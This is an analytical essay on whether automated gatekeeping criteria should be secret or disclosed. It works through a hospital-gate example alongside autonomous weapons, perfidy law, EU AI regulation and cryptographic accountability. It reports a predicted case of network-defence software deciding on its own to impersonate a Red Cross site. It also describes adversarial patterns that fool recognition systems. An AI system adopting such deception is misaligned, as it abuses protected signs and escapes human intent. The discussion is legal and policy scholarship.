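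For scores like these, Cohen and colleagues also found that no policy produces fewer wrongful refusals than full disclosure, and that disclosing nothing never produces more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure does. People who fear being wrongly refused therefore have reason to favour disclosure, while those who fear accepting the wrong person have reason to favour secrecy.

### Whether this applies to enemies

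Most people in these models are applicants, many of them qualified, and the models count a wrongful refusal the same as a wrongful acceptance. Ghalme and colleagues call the error that secrecy adds the "price of opacity". In their model, it could never be positive if only enemies responded to the rule, because secrecy can only turn some of the enemies' successes into failures. Secrecy can reduce error even when qualified people respond too. In one simulation, which drew people from two overlapping groups, it did so however well people guessed the rule. Podimata notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard model of people who know only part of a rule, so the amount of added error in any one study is weak evidence about a gate.

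The hospital has to weigh the harm from secrecy against its benefit. Suppose hiding the score sheet makes two more ambulances a day wait for a search, or 60 a month, and one in 200 of those waits leads to a death. That is an average of 0.3 deaths a month. If hiding the sheet also lowers the chance of a bomb getting in that month from 10% to 5%, secrecy saves lives overall only if the bomb would kill more than six people, as many bombs would. But the benefit disappears once the enemy has learned the sheet by sending empty lorries. By then, crews who come often will have learned it too, but first-time drivers will still be guessing.

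The results also depend on the decision-maker misjudging what people will guess. Ghalme and colleagues call it optimistic because it designs a rule for people who know the rule and then hides the rule from them. A decision-maker who could predict people's guesses could design the rule around those guesses instead. Ghalme and colleagues consider this less realistic, and they are probably right in the case of a bank with thousands of unfamiliar applicants.

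A hospital can reduce the harm to honest crews by hiding only the cues that a real ambulance gives without the crew doing anything. If the gate gives points for the sound of an ambulance's engine, the crew don't need to know. They do need to know about the points for the transponder, because they have to switch it on. Publishing the transponder's points and hiding the engine's would therefore not disadvantage most crews. But the villager's pickup doesn't sound like an ambulance, so the hospital would still need to quickly search vehicles that fail the test.

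### The red cross and the white flag

A red cross on a hospital roof or an ambulance works only if the other side can recognise it. Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Hinck and colleagues point out that the operators of autonomous weapons may be too far away to see any emblem, so the weapon itself has to detect it.

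Even a sign that everyone knows can fail if a machine's criteria for recognising it are secret. Suppose a drone's software can only recognise a cross at least 20 pixels wide, and each pixel covers 10 centimetres of roof, so the cross has to be at least 2 metres wide. A hospital that doesn't know this might paint a 1.5-metre cross, which a human pilot would recognise but the drone wouldn't. Hiding the minimum size gives the drone's owner almost no protection, because an enemy faking the sign would paint the largest cross that fits on the roof.

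Soldiers who want to surrender face a similar problem. A machine might accept raised hands, a white cloth or a rifle on the ground as surrender, and a soldier who guesses wrong may die. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) considers recognising surrender a hard problem for robots, starting with perception. But he suggests that a weapon that cannot recognise it could still be ethical to use if the target has only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. An artillery shell that finds its target seconds before striking might meet this condition, but a drone that circles for two hours does not. The drone's owner therefore has much more reason to make it recognise surrender and to tell the enemy which signals it accepts.

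An army can publish the signals that stop an autonomous weapon from attacking and keep secret the cues that trigger an attack. The enemy would learn how to make the weapon hold its fire, but not how to make it fire on the wrong target. Some enemy soldiers might then use a white cloth to cross open ground safely and start shooting on the other side.

The law of war forbids perfidy, which means leading an opponent to believe that the law protects you, intending to betray that trust. Killing or injuring people by misusing the red cross is a war crime, whereas camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are generally lawful ruses. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), a post on the law-of-war blog Articles of War, explains that armies accepted this limit because if anyone might be pretending, nobody can safely trust a protective sign, and everyone is worse off in the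 long run.

Punishment can protect a sign without secrecy. After paying for paint and lights, the supplier with the tinned food gains 80 units by misusing the emblem. Even if the hospital had published the whole score sheet, a penalty of 400 would make this unprofitable if his chance of being caught afterwards were more than one in five. The penalty wouldn't deter a bomber who expects to die in the explosion, though it might deter the officers who would have to send him. An authenticated emblem is harder to forge, but a soldier surrendering in a trench is unlikely to have a certificate.

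### Whether anyone can betray a machine

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers deceiving a machine. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) tentatively argues that perfidy means deceiving a human, since a machine only carries out its program. Kwik thinks the argument for perfidy would be stronger if a fake emblem also misled a human operator into cancelling a strike. Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* takes a broader view. It would treat the deliberate use of a fake protective cue designed for a machine as perfidy if the cue makes the machine hold its fire and gives the deceiver an opening to harm people.

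If showing a false red cross to an unsupervised drone isn't perfidy, one of the main legal penalties for faking the sign disappears just as machines take over checking for it. Armies would then have a stronger reason to hide which signs their machines accept, and hospitals would find it harder to identify themselves.

Disclosure may also make perfidy easier to prove. Kwik imagines an army that gives its soldiers sunglasses that stop an enemy machine from shooting at them. The army might know only that the sunglasses work, not whether the machine fails to detect the soldiers or classifies them as Red Cross staff. If the army doesn't know which, it is hard to prove that it intended to abuse protected status. If the machine's owner had published the signs that the machine treats as protective, an army that copied one could hardly claim ignorance.

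Sometimes no human may have intended the deception. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) reports a warning from Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that software defending a military network could discover by itself that posing as a Red Cross website stops incoming attacks. This is a prediction, and no one has reported it happening, but it means that an army might have to forbid its own software from using protected signs to keep those signs trustworthy.

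### Civilians who hide from machines

People who don't trust a machine to recognise them as civilians can try to stop it from recognising them or their property at all, as the owners in Zaporizhzhia did by hanging sheeting around propane tanks. Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) shows a T-shirt with a printed pattern that stops a camera system from detecting the wearer as a person, which a civilian might reasonably want where there are many drones.

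Civilians lose their legal protection while they take a direct part in fighting, so it matters whether such a countermeasure counts as an attack. Kwik's answer depends mainly on what harm its user intends or can foresee:

| What the countermeasure does | Whether it is an attack, according to Kwik |
|---|---|
| Makes the machine fire on its own side | Yes |
| Makes it fire on civilians | Yes |
| Makes it waste shots on anything else | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
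| Makes it less accurate in general | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Prevents it from recognising a target | Generally no |

Kwik wrote about armed forces, but the same reasoning suggests that a civilian who only hides is not attacking anyone. He notes that some lawyers might still call a countermeasure an attack if it seriously impaired the other side's military operations. Sheeting around a petrol station's tanks would not have nearly that much effect.

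Hiding can move the danger onto someone else. Suppose a drone picks one of ten petrol stations at random, so each has a 10% chance of being hit. If six cover their tanks with sheeting so that the software no longer recognises them, the other four face a 25% chance each. The six owners have done nothing unlawful, but people who haven't heard about the sheeting are now in more danger. A false target can have the same effect. Kwik recalls that in the Second World War the British sent Germany false intelligence reports to divert its bombers from military targets, and some of the bombs fell on civilian neighbourhoods instead.

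Civilians who don't know a machine's criteria can also make themselves less safe. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a shell pattern that made Google's image classifier identify it as a rifle with about 90% confidence, even when they turned the turtle round. Kwik imagines an army handing out such turtles at a market so that the enemy's automatic guns will shoot the shoppers. Under his rules, that army has attacked civilians, although the guns belong to its opponent.

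The same thing could happen by accident, if a pattern that hides people from one program made them look armed to another. Most civilians could test a shirt only on a surrogate, such as a free image classifier, and could not be sure a particular drone would respond the same way. Like the borrower who altered her application because she had guessed the rule wrongly, they could make a mistake by guessing, but they would have far more to lose. An army could spare them the guesswork by publishing what its machines attack, but it would also be telling enemy soldiers what to hide.

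Soldiers can copy any disguise that works for civilians, and engineers will probably then retrain the machine to ignore it. Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a machine detect dozens of imaginary civilians around a military building, so that it calls off an attack. He is inclined to think this isn't human shielding, the crime of using civilians to protect a military target, because it endangers no real civilians. But an operator who has been fooled once may trust the machine's count less the next time, when the civilians may be real.

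## Accountability: who must be able to see the criteria

Suppose the gate refuses an ambulance and the patient dies while guards search it. Publishing the whole score sheet to explain what happened would help the next bomber. The hospital could instead tell the public how often such mistakes happen, tell the family why the gate refused this ambulance, show an inspector the full criteria, and give a judge the records from that night.

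| Who | What they need to know | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What the gate is for, who is responsible for it and how often it is wrong | Weights and threshold |
| Drivers and patients | How to get in and, after a refusal, the reason for it | Cues that a real ambulance gives without the crew doing anything |
| An overseer | The full criteria, training pictures and test results | Today's random draw and the transponders' private keys |
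| A court | The criteria in force at the time and the log for that vehicle | Criteria the hospital has adopted since |

An overseer is a person or body that is entitled to examine the criteria and could not gain by gaming them. The criteria are kept secret so that gamers don't learn them, which justifies hiding them from an overseer only if the overseer is likely to pass them on. Courts have long handled similar problems. A judge can let one side's lawyers and experts read a confidential document but forbid them to share it, or can read it alone, as often happens with national security material.

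Explanations to drivers need more care, because an enemy can ask for them too. If the hospital told every refused driver their score and the threshold, an enemy could work out all three weights by sending three lorries with one cue each. But guards search every vehicle the gate refuses, so by the end of the search the hospital usually knows whether the driver was genuine. It can then explain the refusal to an ambulance crew and withhold the explanation from the driver of an empty lorry with a freshly painted cross.

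### Secrets that protect the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg's 2019 article set out the conditions under which disclosure leads to gaming. In 2026 they examined the motives of the people who keep the criteria secret. They describe a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has their own interests and knows things the other person can't easily check. In their account, the public is the principal and government bodies are its agents. Private firms that make decisions about jobs, housing, education or credit are also agents, because the law gives them duties to the public.

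The two sides' interests first diverge when the decision-maker designs the system. Good cues are expensive, and outsiders can rarely tell how much better the decisions could have been. Decision-makers may also work hardest to avoid the mistakes that people will notice and blame them for. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of officials who worry more about releasing a defendant who commits another crime than about jailing someone unnecessarily. Similarly, a hospital director may set the threshold higher than patients would want, because the public will hear about a bomb that gets through the gate but few people will hear about a patient who dies in the search queue.

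The decision-maker and the public also have different interests in disclosure, because the decision-maker bears most of the drawbacks, such as embarrassment and lawsuits, while the public gets most of the benefits. A director who hides the score sheet from bombers also hides its high threshold from everyone who might object to it. Cofone and Strandburg don't assume bad faith, and they think warnings about gaming deserve attention, but they argue that the person giving the warning shouldn't also decide whether it justifies secrecy.

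They suggest starting with two things that a decision-maker can disclose without revealing the criteria: how outcomes differ between groups, and an error profile, meaning how often the system makes each type of mistake, overall and for each group. Suppose 1,000 genuine patients arrive at the gate. 800 come in ambulances from large aid organisations, and the gate wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 16. The other 200 come in villagers' pickups, and it wrongly refuses 42% of them, or 84. The overall error rate of 10% might sound acceptable to someone who hasn't seen the rate for pickups.

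Under this proposal, a large difference of this kind would create a presumption against the hospital, which would have to justify the difference or disclose more, perhaps in stages and perhaps only to an auditor. There would be much less pressure to disclose the details of a system that makes few mistakes of any kind in any group. If a system makes many mistakes of every kind, the risk of gaming would seldom justify secrecy, because the system's decisions are hardly worth protecting. A decision-maker who has never measured the errors would fail the minimum standard.

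Cofone and Strandburg also argue that publishing error profiles carries no legitimate gaming risk. That seems right for loan applicants, who can't do much with an error rate, but learning that a hospital's gate often admits disguised lorries could persuade a cautious bomber to attack. A hospital with a weak gate therefore has a real security reason to hide that figure, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. It can still safely publish how often it refuses genuine patients, and show an overseer how often it admits fakes.

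The second figure is also harder to measure. Guards search the vehicles the gate refuses, so the hospital discovers its wrongful refusals, but nobody searches the vehicles it admits. The hospital would have to check some of those at random or send in disguised lorries of its own. An army using drones far behind enemy lines has even less information, since the people who know what the drones hit are mostly on the other side. It would have to estimate the error profile largely from tests.

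The principal-agent argument has a further gap when applied to weapons. An army acts on behalf of its own country's public, but the civilians its drones may kill by mistake usually live elsewhere. They aren't its principal and have no vote, so what they are entitled to know depends on the law of war.

### Whether every extra reader is a possible leak

Officials who want to keep criteria secret often reply that each additional reader is another person who could lose a laptop, take a bribe or talk too much. This is true, but how much it matters depends on how many people know already. If *m* people know a secret and each has a chance *ℓ* of leaking it in a year, the chance that it leaks is

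1 − (1 − *ℓ*)ᵐ.

Suppose *ℓ* is 1% and leaks are independent. If 40 engineers, guards and contractors know the score sheet, the chance of a leak is 33%, and adding three inspectors raises it to 35%. If only five people know, adding three inspectors raises it from 5% to 8%, a much larger proportional increase. The objection is therefore strongest for a small secret that has to last for years, like the design of Germany's pressure mine. It is weak for a gate whose criteria an enemy could work out in five weeks of testing, because three inspectors would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a leak in that time.

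The calculation leaves out the serious risk of theft. An office that keeps the criteria of fifty hospitals is a much more attractive target than any one hospital, and a single break-in could expose all fifty sets. Inspectors can reduce this risk by reading the criteria at each hospital without taking copies.

A copy kept in case of an incident doesn't have to be readable by any one person. The hospital can encrypt it and split the key into three parts, so that any two parts reveal the key but one alone reveals nothing. If a judge, the health ministry and an aid organisation hold one part each, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least two parts leak is about 0.03%. The risk would be higher if all three kept their parts on similar computers, because the same attack might work on all of them.

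Secrecy from overseers also prevents anyone outside the project from finding its mistakes, a risk that the leak calculation leaves out. A designer who missed a shortcut like the grey hulls is unlikely to notice it on a second reading. The harder problem for weapons is finding a suitable overseer. No army will show its criteria to a body that its enemy also trusts, so the overseer usually belongs to the same government, and sometimes to the same ministry, as the people it oversees. Cofone and Strandburg recognise the general difficulty that auditors and agencies have interests of their own, especially when the organisation they examine pays them.

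### What the law requires for weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state must carry out this review while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon. A proper review of an autonomous weapon would have to consider its decision criteria, because they determine what it attacks. But the article doesn't require the state to publish the review or show it to anyone outside the government.

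The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve these weapons before formal development and again before use, but exempts some types, including certain defensive systems. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, which should include spoofing. The directive also applies the department's traceability principle, which says relevant staff should have auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Nearly all of this takes place inside the department, though a law passed in 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

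Many governments want international rules specifically for autonomous weapons and have negotiated for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, while "bearing in mind" national security and commercial secrets. It required those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate its effects. States would investigate suspected violations through "effective internal mechanisms", so an army accused of an unlawful strike could still be the only one to examine the weapon.

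The draft listed legal reviews among things that states "should" do. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, objected that Article 36 already makes them compulsory. By September the text said "must", but Turkey, which hasn't joined the protocol either, stated for the record that this applied to each state only as far as its existing obligations went. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

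Some participants complained at a January consultation that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text, which the experts adopted by consensus in early September, still mentioned none of the three and did not mention explainability either. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report still required the use and expected effects of these weapons to be understandable. That requirement could help a commander without giving a victim's family or a foreign court anything to examine.

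The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that states promised to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026), the experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one immediately. The convention's rules require all 128 parties to agree, so any one of them could block a duty to disclose criteria.

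Frequent changes to the criteria make legal review difficult. The December draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. Lawyers can review new recognition software every few months, but they couldn't keep up with updates every few minutes, which some aircraft software may soon need. The army could instead have its lawyers approve a range of changes in advance. For example, engineers might be free to retrain the software on striped trucks but would need a new review before adding fuel tanks to the list of targets.

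Courts may also be unable to see the criteria. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a state can refuse to disclose information that would harm its national security, though the state and the court should first look for a compromise, such as a summary or a closed hearing. If the state still refuses, judges may have to rely on wreckage and witnesses to determine what a drone was programmed to attack.

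### Civilian systems in the European Union

European law on civilian systems goes much further. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, to record events automatically, and their providers to keep technical documentation. Regulators can examine the documentation and the training data. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other tests have proved insufficient, but they must keep it confidential. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the result.

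Most of these duties were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and credit, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a public database, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and national authorities can read. EU lawmakers evidently thought regulators could have access to a system that is hidden from suspects.

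The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A camera at the gate of an army field hospital would probably be exempt, while the same camera at a civilian hospital would not. The exemption removes the Act's duties where a hidden mistake is most likely to kill someone, but enemies also have the strongest reason to game the criteria there.

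The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on how this right applies when a company claims that the information is a trade secret. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret.

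The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't require that business secrets always come first.

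The ruling is about trade secrets, but the procedure would suit claims that disclosure enables gaming equally well. Someone other than the decision-maker reads the criteria and decides whether disclosing them would do harm. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is what someone trying to game the system wants. The authority would therefore have to consider whether the person could fake those data, since a driver can paint a cross far more easily than a borrower can fake ten years of repaid debts.

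### Filing the criteria in advance

An examiner who sees the criteria only after an incident can't be sure that the gate used them, because the hospital might have rewritten the score sheet afterwards. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They propose using cryptography instead, so that a decision-maker can commit to a rule before using it, keep the rule secret and later prove that it followed the rule.

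At the gate, this would work as follows:

1. The hospital writes its criteria in a file and adds a salt, which here means a long secret random number. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives this string, the hash, to the overseer.
2. For every vehicle, the gate logs the time, the sensor readings, the cues it detected, any random draw and the decision. Each entry also includes a hash of the entry before it. The hospital sends the overseer the latest hash every evening.
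3. After an incident, the hospital gives an examiner the criteria, the salt and the log. The examiner hashes the file again and checks that the result matches the one the hospital filed.
4. The examiner then applies the criteria to the logged sensor readings and checks that they lead to the decision the gate made.

With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so the hospital can't replace the criteria afterwards. It also can't alter an old log entry unnoticed, because that would change every later hash, including those the overseer already has.

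Although nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, anyone can guess the file's contents and check whether the guess produces the same hash. Suppose the hospital has published its weights but wants to hide the threshold, and it files the hash of "threshold = 5" without a salt. An enemy who sees the hash can find the threshold in at most nine guesses, by computing the hashes for thresholds from 1 to 9, without sending any lorries. Hiding the weights as well hardly helps. If each of the three weights is a whole number from 0 to 9 and the threshold is from 1 to 27, there are 10³ × 27 = 27,000 possible score sheets, and an ordinary computer can try them all in under a second.

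A random 128-bit salt prevents this because the enemy would have to guess the salt too, which is as hard as guessing a key of that length. Unlike websites, which usually store salts next to the password hashes, the hospital must keep its salt secret until it opens the file. It also needs a new salt for each score sheet, because opening one file would otherwise reveal a shared salt and let anyone guess the others.

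A dishonest hospital could still exploit several loopholes. It could file the hashes of twenty different score sheets and, after an incident, open whichever one looked best, so the overseer must accept only one hash per gate per period. The hospital could also claim to have lost the salt, so it should deposit a copy, perhaps encrypted with the split key described earlier. Finally, it could fail to log a vehicle. The hashes wouldn't reveal this, but the ambulance service's records might.

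If the hospital files a new hash only when it changes the score sheet, even honest filings reveal to an enemy when to start testing again. The hospital can avoid this by filing a new hash with a new salt every Monday, whether or not it has changed the sheet.

### Proving that a draw was fair

If the gate chooses between rules at random, the examiner also has to know that nobody rigged the draws. Kroll and colleagues use the US green card lottery as an example. In 2011 the State Department told about 22,000 people that they had won, then cancelled the results because a programming error had selected most of the winners from the first two days of applications.

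Computers usually produce random draws from a starting number called a seed. The examiner can rerun the draws from the recorded seed, but that doesn't show that the hospital picked the seed honestly. Suppose a corrupt official wants rule A, which the gate uses 4/11 of the time, to apply to ten particular vehicles. The chance that a random seed does this is (4/11)¹⁰, or about one in 25,000, so a computer can find one that works in moments by trying many seeds.

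The hospital can rule this out by filing a salted hash of a secret seed before an outside body publishes an unpredictable random number. The gate then calculates its draws from the seed and the public number. The official can't choose a useful seed without knowing the public number, and an enemy can't predict the draws from the public number alone.

Logging is harder for weapons. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia flew without a radio, so any record of what its camera saw would have been destroyed with it or left for the other side to find. If a drone encrypted its log with an overseer's public key, an enemy who recovered the log couldn't read it, but the overseer would get it only if the enemy handed it over. The owner could still file the recognition software before launch, which would let an examiner test how that software responds to similar scenes.

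### Zero-knowledge proofs

After an incident, the examiner in this procedure has to read the criteria, and everyone else has to trust the examiner. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for an examiner to read the criteria, because it lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Let *h* be the hash that the hospital filed, *x* the sensor readings for one ambulance and *y* the gate's decision. The hospital proves that it knows criteria *C* and a salt *s* such that

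*H*(*C*, *s*) = *h* and *C*(*x*) = *y*,

where *H* is the hash function. The ambulance crew can check the proof on their own computer. They learn that the gate applied the filed rule to their vehicle, but not what the rule is. If many drivers check their proofs against the same hash, they can also be sure that the hospital used the same rule for all of them. This largely answers the objection about leaks, since the proof gives the crew nothing to leak except the decision itself, which they already knew.

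The hospital could also prove a general fact about its criteria, such as that every vehicle with a valid transponder reply and a red cross gets in, without revealing the weights or the threshold. It should choose facts that help ambulance crews more than they help an enemy, as this one does if the transponder's reply depends on a key.

Producing a proof takes far more computation than making the decision. The extra computation hardly matters when the system only adds up three scores, but it does when a camera uses a model with millions of parameters. The gate could decide at once and produce the proof later, or the hospital could prepare proofs only for disputed decisions. Proofs also do not stop an enemy from probing the gate with lorries.

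A proof can show that the hospital followed its rule, but not that the rule was a good one. A hospital could file a score sheet that refuses every pickup, log each refusal accurately and produce a valid proof for each one, even when a villager died outside. If mud hid an ambulance's cross, the proof would confirm that the gate had correctly scored a vehicle without a visible cross. Someone still has to read the criteria, or at least the error profile, to judge whether a threshold puts patients at too much risk.

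### Publishing retired criteria

Once a score sheet is out of use and reveals little about its successor, the hospital no longer needs to hide it from enemies. It can then publish the sheet and the salt, and anyone can check them against the filed hash. A field hospital that writes a completely new sheet every three weeks could publish each one soon after replacing it. A director who knows that patients' families will read the threshold in a month has a reason to choose it more carefully.

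The old sheet can count as "out of use" only once the old disguises have stopped working, because until then people could still use it to get in. A retired recognition model can stay sensitive for even longer. If engineers trained its replacement on the same pictures, the old model would be a good stand-in for working out how to fool the new one. The hospital may have to wait until the training pictures have changed too before it releases the old model. Meanwhile, it could publish the error profile and let an overseer examine the model.

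An organisation that only has to disclose retired criteria may be tempted never to retire them. The overseer should therefore set a publication date when the hospital files the hash, and the hospital should need the overseer's permission to postpone it. Late publication also harms people who want to sue. If they have three years to bring a claim but the criteria stay secret for five, they will learn too late why the gate refused them. Legislators could start the three years on the day of publication, or let a judge read the criteria earlier.
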